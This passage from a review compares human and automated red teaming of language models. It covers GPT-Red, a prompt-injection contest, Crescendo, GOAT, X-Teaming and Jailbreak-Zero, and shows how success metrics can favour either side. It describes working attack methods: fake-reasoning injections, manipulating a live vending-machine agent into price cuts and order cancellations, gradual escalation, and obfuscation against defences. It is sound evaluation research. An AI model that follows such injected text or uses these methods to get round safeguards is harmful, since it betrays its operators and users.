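The attacker in that experiment was an ordinary prompted model without GPT-Red's training, so the gain came from the feedback alone. The task was direct injection, and all the independent attacks came from the same model, so the result doesn't show that revising one attack is better than running an equally large ensemble of different attacks.

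Specialized training can also raise an attacker above the level its general capability would predict. GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, but in a separate test with indirect injections it had a higher ASR than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, and it tended to use the tool more. The two models also attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

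GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can transfer to the real system if the attacker has a close copy to practise on.

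### The contest behind the human figure

OpenAI's most striking result is a comparison with people who took part in a public contest in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 people with varying experience of red teaming. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

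Participants attacked 13 models under disguised names: three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, two Amazon Nova models and four open-weight models. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was working on a user's task, and participants wrote text for an email, web page or file that the agent would read. They could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly what action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide the attack from the user in its final answer.

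Participants could test an attack and change it before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts). The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The group's combined coverage was much higher. Excluding four trial scenarios, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 (35.1%). No model had a lower share than Opus.

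A few participants had ideas that worked across many scenarios and models. One participant's template, which presented the situation as a simulation, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks collected from the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. It may therefore be worth looking for attacks on the most robust model first, then trying them on others.

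### What the 84% and 13% measure

OpenAI built its own copy of the contest's test and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in it. The public announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. The human figure is almost certainly not a measure of coverage, although the comparison makes it look like one.

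By the contest's results, 13% is too low to be the share of scenarios that participants broke as a group. Their lowest combined coverage of any model was 35.1%, on Claude Opus 4.5, so their coverage of GPT-5.1 must have been at least that high. A selection of the contest's successful attacks also includes 109 on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios, which is 32% even if all 41 scenarios are counted.

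The 13% is more likely to be the average success of individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average attack success rate. They found that GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the target, did about as well as people. One blind attempt would be unlikely to match the combined coverage of a crowd that could keep testing and revising. Across all 13 models in the contest, 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded. This is close to OpenAI's figure, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

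The number of queries is also uncertain. The contest included GPT-5.1 only in its second wave, and it was the only model that participants attacked fewer than about 9,000 times. They spread those attempts unevenly over the scenarios. GPT-Red could query its target repeatedly, and its success rate rose with more queries, but neither the paper's text nor the announcement states how many it used to reach 84%.

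GPT-Red had other advantages over the human participants. It had trained against earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, so it had plenty of experience with GPT-5.1 or its close relatives, while the participants did not know which model they were attacking. GPT-Red may also have seen token probabilities, which the participants did not see. GPT-5.1 ran with its thinking mode off in the contest, and OpenAI does not specify whether the copy GPT-Red attacked used the same setting.

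The comparison is therefore strong evidence that GPT-Red, with its tool, does much better than a typical human attack on these scenarios. It doesn't show that GPT-Red covers more scenarios than hundreds of people together, or that it would beat the best of them with equal access. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

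One of GPT-Red's best-known tactics shows how hard it is to credit an idea to either human or model red teamers. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that it could write text resembling the target's reasoning, which the target treated as its own. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, and Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers found it at about the same time. People in the contest had also used fake reasoning. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3% of attempts.

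### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and had trained several previous models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 came before all of these models, so the 84% figure is for a model without this training. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 failed in OpenAI's tests, and the first result is for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Attacks | Failure rate |
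|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in a copy of the contest | Below 4% |
| Indirect injections held back from training | From 11% to just under 50% |
| People's injections from the contest, sent again | 0% |

The 0.05% is the most impressive of these figures, but also the one training was most likely to improve, because the model had been trained on attacks from the same attacker. This rate is per attempt, so 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

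The attacks held back from training were a harder test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole sets of tasks, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. Some of the recorded failures were labeling errors or ambiguous cases, so the true failure rates are probably somewhat lower.

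The 0% result for human attacks is weak evidence of what people could do now, because nobody revised those attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's answers. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, which rules out blanket refusal, the easiest way to lower a failure rate.

### Jailbreaks, conversations and images

GPT-Red's results come almost entirely from prompt injections. Its direct injections resemble jailbreaks in that the attacker writes to the model as a user, but many of them aim for harmless output. In one task, the attacker won if the target used the word "applesauce", which the developer had banned. A model that fails such tasks only 0.05% of the time is very good at following the developer's rules. It could still give harmful answers when no developer rule forbids them.

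GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks. In those tasks, a grader compared the target's answer with the most harmful answer possible, and the attacker's reward rose the closer the two were. This reward is less dependable than a program's check of whether an injection worked, so a jailbreak attacker has more opportunity to get a high reward without eliciting anything dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images, and that they plan to extend its training on all three. They do not report how much worse it is at them, so these are probable weaknesses without a measured drop in success. The gap in multi-turn training matters when comparing GPT-Red with people because most of the successful human jailbreaks in the 2024 study took more than one turn. The contest that produced the 84% figure gave each attack only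 one chance to influence the agent, so it did not test multi-turn attacks.

The results of Kritz and colleagues remain more relevant to jailbreaks over several turns, even though the models they attacked are now old. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they used fixed prompts, whereas an attacker like GPT-Red would revise each prompt after a refusal.

The evidence on images is mainly examples. In one, GPT-Red used an image generator to make a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address on it. The rules for such tasks require the image to keep any facts the agent needs for the user's request, so that the attacker cannot simply replace useful material. The receipt shows that GPT-Red can carry an attack over from text to images, but measuring its success rate would require a set of image tasks that it had not seen in training.

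## Variety of tactics and adaptation to a defence

Early on, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers that learn from their successes commonly do. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) states that automated red teamers typically either repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. The people in the 2024 comparison instead watched how each defence reacted and changed tactics to suit it.

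### Why rewarding success narrows a search

Suppose an attacker model can use two tactics, one that succeeds 60% of the time and another that succeeds 50% of the time. Its average reward is 0.55 if it splits its attempts evenly between them and 0.60 if it uses only the first. Training therefore pushes it towards the first tactic, even if the second works on behaviours where the first never does.

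A bonus for novelty can cause the opposite problem. If an attack gets one point for succeeding and another for being completely new, a new attack that never works scores 1, while a familiar one that works 60% of the time averages only 0.6. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because an attack must then be both new and successful to score highly. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that bonuses for differing from past attacks increase variety at first but have less effect as training continues, and it presents a method for training attackers that addresses this.

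### Measures of variety

The most common measure of variety uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so two nearly identical prompts have a distance close to 0. The average distance over many pairs is the score for the whole set.

This score is easy to calculate, but it mixes differences in tactic with differences in subject. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two prompts that use the same tactic, asking for a satirical article, but concern different kinds of harm. Attackers can also raise the score by padding their prompts with arbitrary text, so the team penalised long prompts. Even then, one attacker whose attacks looked fairly uniform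 to a human reader scored four times as high as the least varied attacker.

Counting distinct tactics is closer to what a tester wants to know, but the count depends on the list of tactics. Li and colleagues used seven labels for human jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues used 67 tactics, and WildTeaming found 5,688. A tester who uses a short list may put a new tactic under an existing label. The count also doesn't show whether the tactics succeed on different behaviours, which determines how much they add to union coverage.

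A third measure is how many kinds of risk an attacker can expose. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, divide unsafe content into categories and count a category as covered if more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed there, leaving out prompts that closely resemble earlier successes. For P categories and L languages, the formula is:

coverage = (number of category and language pairs with an ASR above 10%) / (P × L)

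An attacker can reach full coverage with a single tactic that works on every subject. The threshold also hides large differences, since success rates of 11% and 90% count equally and a rate of 9% does not count. Hu and colleagues suggest measuring coverage when the goal is to discover risks, variety when it is to produce training data, and similarity to real users' prompts when it is to estimate how often a product will fail in ordinary use.

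### Rewarding attacks for being different

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI separated choosing goals from writing attacks. A language model first produces many goals, and a second model learns to write attacks for whichever goal it receives. The goals are easy to vary because they do not need to come with working attacks.

For jailbreaks, the team started with an Anthropic dataset of prompts written by human red teamers. A language model turned each prompt into a goal and a test of whether an attack achieved it. The test is a yes-or-no question about the target's response, such as whether it explains a particular crime in detail. Another language model estimates the probability that the answer is yes.

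Varied goals alone did not produce varied tactics, so the attacker makes a series of attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, its reward includes this term:

difference = 1 − max sim(style of the new attack, style of an earlier attack)

The maximum is taken over every earlier attempt in the series, so an attack scores well only if it differs from all of them. To isolate style, the researchers subtracted from each attack's embedding the part that lay in the subspace spanned by the goals' embeddings. The remainder mostly described how the attack asked for something rather than what it asked for. They multiplied the difference term by the scores for success and length.

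The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 goals it had not seen in training. The table shows average results, with three training runs for each trained attacker.

| Attacker | ASR per attempt | Average distance | Average distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
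| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier method with a novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt per goal in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Series of attempts, rewarded for any difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Series of attempts, rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded only for success wrote almost the same attack every time. Rewarding differences in style as well lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points and increased the distance in style almost tenfold. The exact trade-off is uncertain because results varied between training runs, with a spread of 13 points for the last attacker and 42 for the earlier method.

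The 79% also overstates how well the attacker achieved its varied goals, because an attempt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the answer, whatever the goal was. When attempts were judged by the tests for their specific goals, the two attackers that made a series of attempts in training succeeded only 3% of the time, and the one that made a single attempt succeeded 15% of the time. The training reward averaged the filter's score with the result of the goal's test, and the attackers mostly learned to elicit answers that the filter flagged.

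This conflict did not arise with indirect prompt injections, where the goal's test was the only measure of success. There, the attacker rewarded for differences in style succeeded on 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. Its distance in style was 0.62, compared with 0.78 for the untrained attacker.

ASR per behaviour would not have shown the difference between a varied attacker and a repetitive one. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of the ten jailbreak attempts at each goal, the attacker trained only to succeed and those trained on a series of attempts all reached 100%, even though blocking the first attacker's one tactic would have stopped nearly all its attacks.

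### Variety from thousands of separate attempts

Researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University developed Jailbreak-Zero, which begins without any training. A language model generates thousands of prompts from a description of a category of unsafe content, without access to the target's answers. Each prompt goes to the target five times and counts as a success only if a judge model marks all five answers as unsafe.

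Hu and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, with 20,000 prompts in each of 14 categories. They then trained the attacker to prefer its successful prompts to its failures. In the table, "topics" is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category. "Realism" measures how predictable the prompts are to a small model trained on real users' messages. A score of 1 would mean they are as predictable as the real messages.

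| Attacker | Categories covered | Average ASR | Topics | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes, with similar examples removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| As above, also trained to prefer realistic prompts | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

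Training on successful attacks more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) but slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing similar examples from the training data then nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the ASR by less than four percentage points. Much of the loss of variety therefore seems to have come from repetition in the training examples, which is easier to fix than a conflict between success and variety.

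The paper describes its trained attackers as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure could improve without another getting worse. The results show only that the last attacker in the table beat the untrained one on all four measures, and another method might do better still. The topic count is also a weak measure of variety in tactics, since an attacker could apply one kind of framing to hundreds of topics.

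Too much training narrowed the attacker in another way, by making it too specialised in what worked on the categories it was trained on. Hu and colleagues trained versions of the attacker on nine categories and tested them on the other five. Moderate training raised the ASR two- to fourfold even on the unfamiliar categories, but performance there started to decline when training used more than about 3,000 examples per category.

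Retraining also helped the attacker stay effective as the target changed. The team twice gave the target further safety training on attacks they had found. The untrained attacker's ASR fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, a relative drop of about a third. The ASR of an attacker retrained against each new version fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, or about a fifth, and the number of topics it covered hardly changed.

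Even without training, a large number of varied prompts could break a strong defence. On HarmBench, Hu and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts per behaviour, tested them on two open models and used the best 30. Those 30 prompts broke 83% of behaviours on RR, the circuit-breaker model on which human red teamers had broken 51.7% in 2024. The two tests used different sets of behaviours and judging procedures. RR was also one of the models used to select the prompts, so the program could make thousands of attempts at each behaviour. Still, the result shows that a single-turn attack in readable English can get past RR without adapting its wording to earlier answers.

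### Recombination and invention

An attacker that uses varied tactics may still only be recombining published methods. *Claudini* (2026) offers a way to examine this, because its AI agents design white-box attack algorithms of the same kind as GCG instead of writing jailbreaks. Each agent starts with 33 existing methods and their results, writes a new method, tests it with a fixed amount of computation and uses the result to plan the next one.

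The agents' methods outperformed the existing ones. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new method got 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, methods the agents had developed on other models reached a 100% attack success rate for prompt injections, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automated tuning.

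Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to help the search when it stopped improving, such as changing some tokens at random, and they contributed little to the best results. The best method for forcing a model to output random tokens was a recombination of published methods. The best method against the safeguard model did include one of these new ideas, but it succeeded on only two more of the 40 requests than a plain hybrid of two published methods.

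The researchers also repeated the random-token task with GCG as the only starting method. The table shows each agent's lowest loss, a measure of how improbable the target output still was.

| Agent | Loss with 33 starting methods | Loss with only GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Both agents did much worse without the library, although they still had internet access. Opus 4.6 found another published attack online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. The experiment therefore measures the value of a curated library more than the ability to invent attacks from scratch. Opus 4.6's result was still better than the 3.78 that the best existing method achieved at its original settings, though automated tuning brought that method down to 1.70.

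*Claudini* attributes the lack of new ideas partly to the experiment's design. The agents had to test every idea with a full attack, whereas a human researcher can try out part of an idea and examine why it fails. The paper therefore treats its results as a lower limit on what such agents can do. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it with a different design.

GPT-Red provides better evidence of invention. In its announcement, OpenAI credits an early version with finding fake chain-of-thought attacks, which reached success rates above 95% on GPT-5.1. Other researchers also found these attacks. Still, GPT-Red trained against changing opponents, which gave it a stronger incentive to find new attacks than the agents in *Claudini* had. But one discovery is not enough to estimate how often such training will produce another.

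### How people adapted to each defence

In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues asked the red teamers what they had noticed about each defence and which tactics had worked. Answering was optional and only a few people commented on each defence, but they described quite different approaches.

| Defence | What red teamers noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| RR | Certain terms turned the answer into gibberish, which ruined the rest of the conversation | Used obfuscation and harmless-looking steps, and largely gave up direct requests |
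| DERTA | The model often became helpful again after a refusal | Tried direct requests first, then persisted or restated the context |
| LAT | The model cut answers short and rarely recovered after a refusal | Pretended to be innocent, or changed the genre or format of the answer |
| CYGNET | The model could still converse normally after the defence had reacted | Used direct requests, harmless-looking steps or false supporting material |
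| RMU | The model resisted fictional framing, which usually works well | Used obfuscation, indirect reasoning and gradual steps |

When attacking RR, the red teamers noticed that the defence reacted more to the model's output than to their requests. Disguising a request was not enough, because the answer could still contain a term that triggered the defence. One person asked harmless questions to find out which terms triggered it, then started a new conversation that avoided them. Most automated attacks in the study had no comparable way to probe a defence beforehand.

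Red teamers also dropped tactics that had worked on other defences. One had often used a particular disguise on CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT and switched to asking for a different tone. Another found that many of the tactics that had worked on DERTA failed on CYGNET, and estimated that each success took 10 to 15 minutes longer there. The difference was smaller across all the red teamers, who averaged 16.5 minutes on CYGNET and 12.6 on DERTA.

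The comments are not reliable enough to rank tactics. One person found fictional framing much less effective than usual on DERTA, while another said it worked well. Li and colleagues' labels also show obfuscation, harmless-looking steps and direct requests succeeding on all the HarmBench defences. Much of the adaptation therefore seems to have involved finding the version of a tactic that suited a defence, a skill that a count of broad categories would not measure.

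### Programs that plan and revise a conversation

Several automated attacks imitate this process by adjusting their messages to the target's replies during a conversation. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, uses a single strategy, starting with harmless questions and gradually escalating. The attacker's messages need not contain anything plainly harmful, and if the target refuses, the attacker goes back and rewords the question.

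The Microsoft researchers first tested the attack by hand on seven chat systems and models, using ten tasks for each and at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases, although in two a filter then acted on the answer. In the automated version, a language model writes the questions and a judge model checks progress. A second judge reviews the first, which sometimes detected that the target had completed the task but refused to label it a success. On a standard set of requests, the researchers report success rates 29–61% higher than those of other attacks on GPT-4, and 49–71% higher on Gemini Pro.

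GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), a system from Meta, can switch tactics. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, gave an attacker model descriptions of seven tactics taken from human red teaming and published research. At each turn, the model goes through four steps:

1. Describe how the target responded to the last message.
2. Consider how far the conversation has moved towards the goal.
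3. Choose one or more tactics for the next message.
4. Write the message.

GOAT usually began with a hypothetical scenario and used a more even mix of tactics by the last turn. With ten conversations per behaviour, each up to five turns long, it elicited 97% of 100 behaviours from Llama 3.1 8B and 88% from GPT-4 Turbo. An unsafe reply at any turn of any conversation counted as a success, so the judge could examine up to 50 replies per behaviour, which increases the risk of false successes. GOAT did better than Crescendo under the same five-turn limit, but that limit favours GOAT because Crescendo needs more turns to escalate.

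*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. A planner writes up to 50 plans for each behaviour, each with a persona, a context, an approach and an outline of the conversation. An attacker follows one plan at a time, and a verifier rates every reply from 1 to 5. If the rating drops, an optimiser rewrites the attacker's message up to four times. If the outline runs out before the attack succeeds, the planner extends it.

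X-Teaming's attack success rate was 98.1% on DeepSeek V3, 94.3% on GPT-4o and 67.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *ATTCK-R* (2026) points out that these tests were mainly on models with little or no added protection. On a model trained to resist multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming reached 91.8%, while ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn attack, reached 21.4%.

X-Teaming's plans varied more than the messages it sent, with average embedding distances of 0.702 and 0.466 respectively. ActorAttack's distances were 0.278 and 0.288, so X-Teaming was more varied on both measures, but its lead was much smaller in the messages. Increasing the number of plans from ten to 40 raised X-Teaming's success rate on the model with multi-turn training from 70.7% to 97.6%. Each plan was also another attempt, so the increase may not have come from variety.

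Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attack needs a list of different strategies. They compared repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, randomized enough that each conversation differed, with runs that each used a new X-Teaming strategy. Both methods rewrote failed messages and managed the conversation in the same way. Crescendo reached a high ASR within the first few runs, and X-Teaming eventually caught up. The long list of strategies therefore gave no lasting advantage in ASR, though the test did not measure whether the two methods found different weaknesses.

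Zhang and colleagues also compared the complete attacks with a limit of ten messages, counting a success only if three judges agreed.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% |

Rahman and colleagues listed Crescendo's attack success rate on GPT-4o as 46.0%, less than half of X-Teaming's. But under equal limits, Crescendo did slightly better than X-Teaming on three of the four targets. Both attacks also did better than three others that write their messages before the conversation starts. When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks, how an attack wrote its messages affected success the most. This suggests that responding to the target's answers matters more than having many strategies, although the methods differed in other ways too.

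The best combination used Crescendo's method for writing messages and X-Teaming's methods for revising them and managing the conversation. It beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. These programs can therefore do part of what the human red teamers described, but they adapt mainly while attempting a single behaviour. GOAT, for example, starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, while people carried lessons from one behaviour and defence to the next. Pavlova and colleagues suggest adding a memory and teaching the attacker which sequences of tactics work best.

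### How people and programs share the work

Pavlova and colleagues propose that people explore new areas of risk while programs test known ones at scale. One reason is that an automated attacker needs a definition of success before it can start. At OpenAI, people review the results of a red teaming exercise and decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. The company used this approach to prepare its o1 models. Outside red teamers tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks and their risks in areas such as natural science and attack planning.

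People also supply ideas for programs to vary. Beutel and colleagues took their jailbreak goals from human prompts, and GOAT's tactics came partly from human testing. Li and colleagues suggest using their human jailbreaks to train automated multi-turn attackers. A program can produce many variations on a single human idea, but they will tend to stay close to it, so the choice of starting examples still matters.

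Programs are most useful when a developer needs large amounts of training data. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to produce 30,000 conversations from 10,000 harmful behaviours. Human red teamers could not write that many conversations at a reasonable cost. Models trained on part of this set resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on an earlier, much smaller set.

OpenAI has changed how it describes the contribution of human red teamers. In 2024 it wrote that automated methods struggled to produce attacks that were both successful and tactically varied. In 2026, when announcing GPT-Red, it wrote that human exercises could not supply enough volume or variety for training. Both statements can be true, because people may have more original ideas while a program produces many more usable variations. OpenAI still uses human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red.

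Judging results may come to limit human red teamers more than writing attacks does. OpenAI expects that as models become more capable, red teamers will need more specialised knowledge to tell whether an answer is harmful. A program can produce thousands of apparent successes in chemistry or biology, but someone has to check at least a sample of them.

Developers also still support paid contests, which bring in ideas from people they would not otherwise hire. In October 2026, Gray Swan AI, which ran the 2025 contest on indirect injections, relaunched Arena, its platform for such contests. New contests are needed because old attacks soon stop working, as those from the 2025 contest did on GPT-5.6.

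## What makes a comparison between people and programs fair

In 2024, people broke more behaviours than six automated attacks did, and by 2026 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-Red did far better than people. The programs had improved a great deal, but the rules for counting success had also changed. Changing those rules can change which side appears to do better, even when the attacks and the model's answers stay the same.

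### One set of results, two winners

In a hypothetical test, four people and one program attack the same 20 scenarios. Each person makes ten attempts per scenario, and the program makes 100. Individually, the people break eight, seven, five and four scenarios, which comes to 15 different scenarios as a group. The program breaks 12, five of them within its first ten attempts on each. The people succeed in 40 of their 800 attempts, and the program succeeds in 60 of its 2,000. Each person works ten hours at $60 an hour, and the program's computation costs $120.

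| Rule | People | Program | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken by anyone | 15 of 20 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | People |
| Scenarios broken by the best person | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | Program |
| Scenarios broken by the average person | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | Program |
| Scenarios broken within ten attempts (average person) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | People |
| Successful attempts | 5% | 3% | People |
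| Cost per scenario broken | $160 | $10 | Program |

These rules are all valid, but they suit different decisions. A developer about to release an agent to the public needs to know what a crowd would find, while one choosing between hiring another tester and running the program again cares more about cost. The $2,400 spent on people would buy 20 runs of the program. Those runs might break more than 15 scenarios, or they might break the same 12 each time, so the cost per scenario in a single run doesn't show which is the better purchase.

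### A crowd or one person

Pooling everyone's results measures the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, which grows with the number of people. If each person had an independent 30% chance of breaking each scenario, four people would break 76% of the scenarios on average and ten would break 97%. A pooled score therefore means little without the number of people behind it. CAISI, an AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, pooled results this way when it summarised the 2025 contest on indirect injections, checking whether at least one attempt succeeded. Participants in that contest succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts but 35% of scenarios.

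Judging human red teaming by the average participant can make it look too weak. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests attract many beginners, as well as people who submit the same text repeatedly, possibly with a script. Judging it by the best participant can make it look too strong, because the top scorer among hundreds is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. It would be better to define the group before the test, for example by experience, and then publish everyone's results.

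The definition of an expert can change the outcome of a comparison. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measures an AI system's hacking ability by how long human experts take to complete tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depends on what share of the top human teams count as experts. If only the fastest teams count, their shorter times lower the estimate for the AI.

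### Queries, time and money

Giving people and programs the same number of queries favours people, who can spend ten minutes thinking about each message, while giving them the same amount of time favours programs, which can send hundreds of messages while a person writes a few. Nasr and colleagues note that a program may need far more attempts than a person and still take fewer hours or find more breaks.

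People and programs can be compared by cost, but which costs to include is open to argument. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives the running costs of two versions of ARTEMIS, an AI agent that looks for security flaws in computer networks. One cost $18.21 an hour and the other $59, and they found similar numbers of flaws. A professional's salary of $125,034 a year works out at about $60 an hour, so only the cheaper version offered a clear saving. ARTEMIS also reported more false positives than the people did, and paying someone to check them adds to its cost.

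Stating the limits in advance at least lets readers see the terms of the comparison. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), four AI agents received the same information about each challenge as the human teams. The agents had up to three attempts per challenge with each model and a spending limit on each challenge. Nguyen and colleagues suggest going further and plotting success against the budget. In the invented test, such a plot would show the average person ahead at ten attempts per scenario and how much the program gained from its other 90 attempts.

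### Automated and manual attacks on Crucible

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a free platform from the security company Dreadnode. The attempts spanned 400 days, ending in March 2025. Many challenges involved extracting a secret from a language model or misusing a tool it controlled. Most of the models are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send their prompts. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

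These are shares of user–challenge pairs, each made up of one user working on one challenge. A pair succeeded if the user eventually solved the challenge, whereas only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The paper also says that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but this figure matches the share of pairs (347 of 6,627).

Users chose their own method, so the two groups probably differed in skill and persistence. Writing a program takes commitment, while the manual group included everyone who sent a few messages and left. The median user made only 18 attempts. The sorting rules added to this difference by labelling every session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up early counted mainly as manual failures. Programs also made more attempts, which raises the success rate per challenge even if the prompts are no better.

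Self-selection could also have helped the manual group. A user who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so easy successes tend to count as manual. The median successful attack took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but Mulla and colleagues warn that this gap partly reflects which challenges people chose to automate.

The mix of challenges explains little of the gap between manual and automated success rates. It could create a gap if people automated mostly where automation works well. On two challenges, including one with a hidden database table, users automated in 85% and 48% of pairs, and nobody succeeded by hand. But weighting each challenge's manual success rate by the number of users who automated there gives about 48%, almost the same as the reported 47.6%. Without those two challenges, the weighted rates are about 54% for manual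 and 71% for automated approaches. Most of the gap is therefore more likely due to differences between the users, differences in the number of attempts, and any real benefit of automation.

Mulla and colleagues discuss the selection problem and publish results for each challenge, but they did not compare users of similar skill or with equal numbers of attempts. They report separate success rates for the 160 purely automated pairs (76.9%) and the 187 in which users combined manual and automated methods (63.1%), but their headline figure counts both groups as automated. The labels are also uncertain. One language model classified 580 sessions as automated and another classified 881, and the team acknowledges that some manual sessions were probably labelled automated.

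People wrote the programs and often chose the strategy, so the study compares two ways for people to do red teaming. Its results are better evidence for giving red teamers tools than for replacing them.

### How judge errors add up

False successes accumulate across the attacks in an ensemble, just as they do across hundreds of prompts for one request. If the judge has an independent probability fᵢ of wrongly marking the answer to attack i as a success, the chance of at least one false success on a behaviour that no attack really breaks is:

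F = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ)

If the true union coverage is C and the judge misses no real successes, the expected measured coverage is:

C + (1 − C) × F

Suppose a test runs six attacks on 240 behaviours, with a true coverage of 10% and a 3% chance of a false success for each attack. The chance of at least one false success on a behaviour, F, is then 1 − 0.97⁶, or 16.7%, and the measured coverage is 10% + 90% × 16.7%, or 25%. Of the 60 behaviours counted as broken, 36 are false successes. If each attack could submit ten answers per behaviour, with any of them enough to count, the measured coverage would rise to about 86%.

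If a person with the same true coverage submits one finished attack per behaviour, the judge has only one chance per behaviour to make this mistake. The person's measured coverage would be 12.7%, so the same judge would make the ensemble look about twice as good as an equally successful person.

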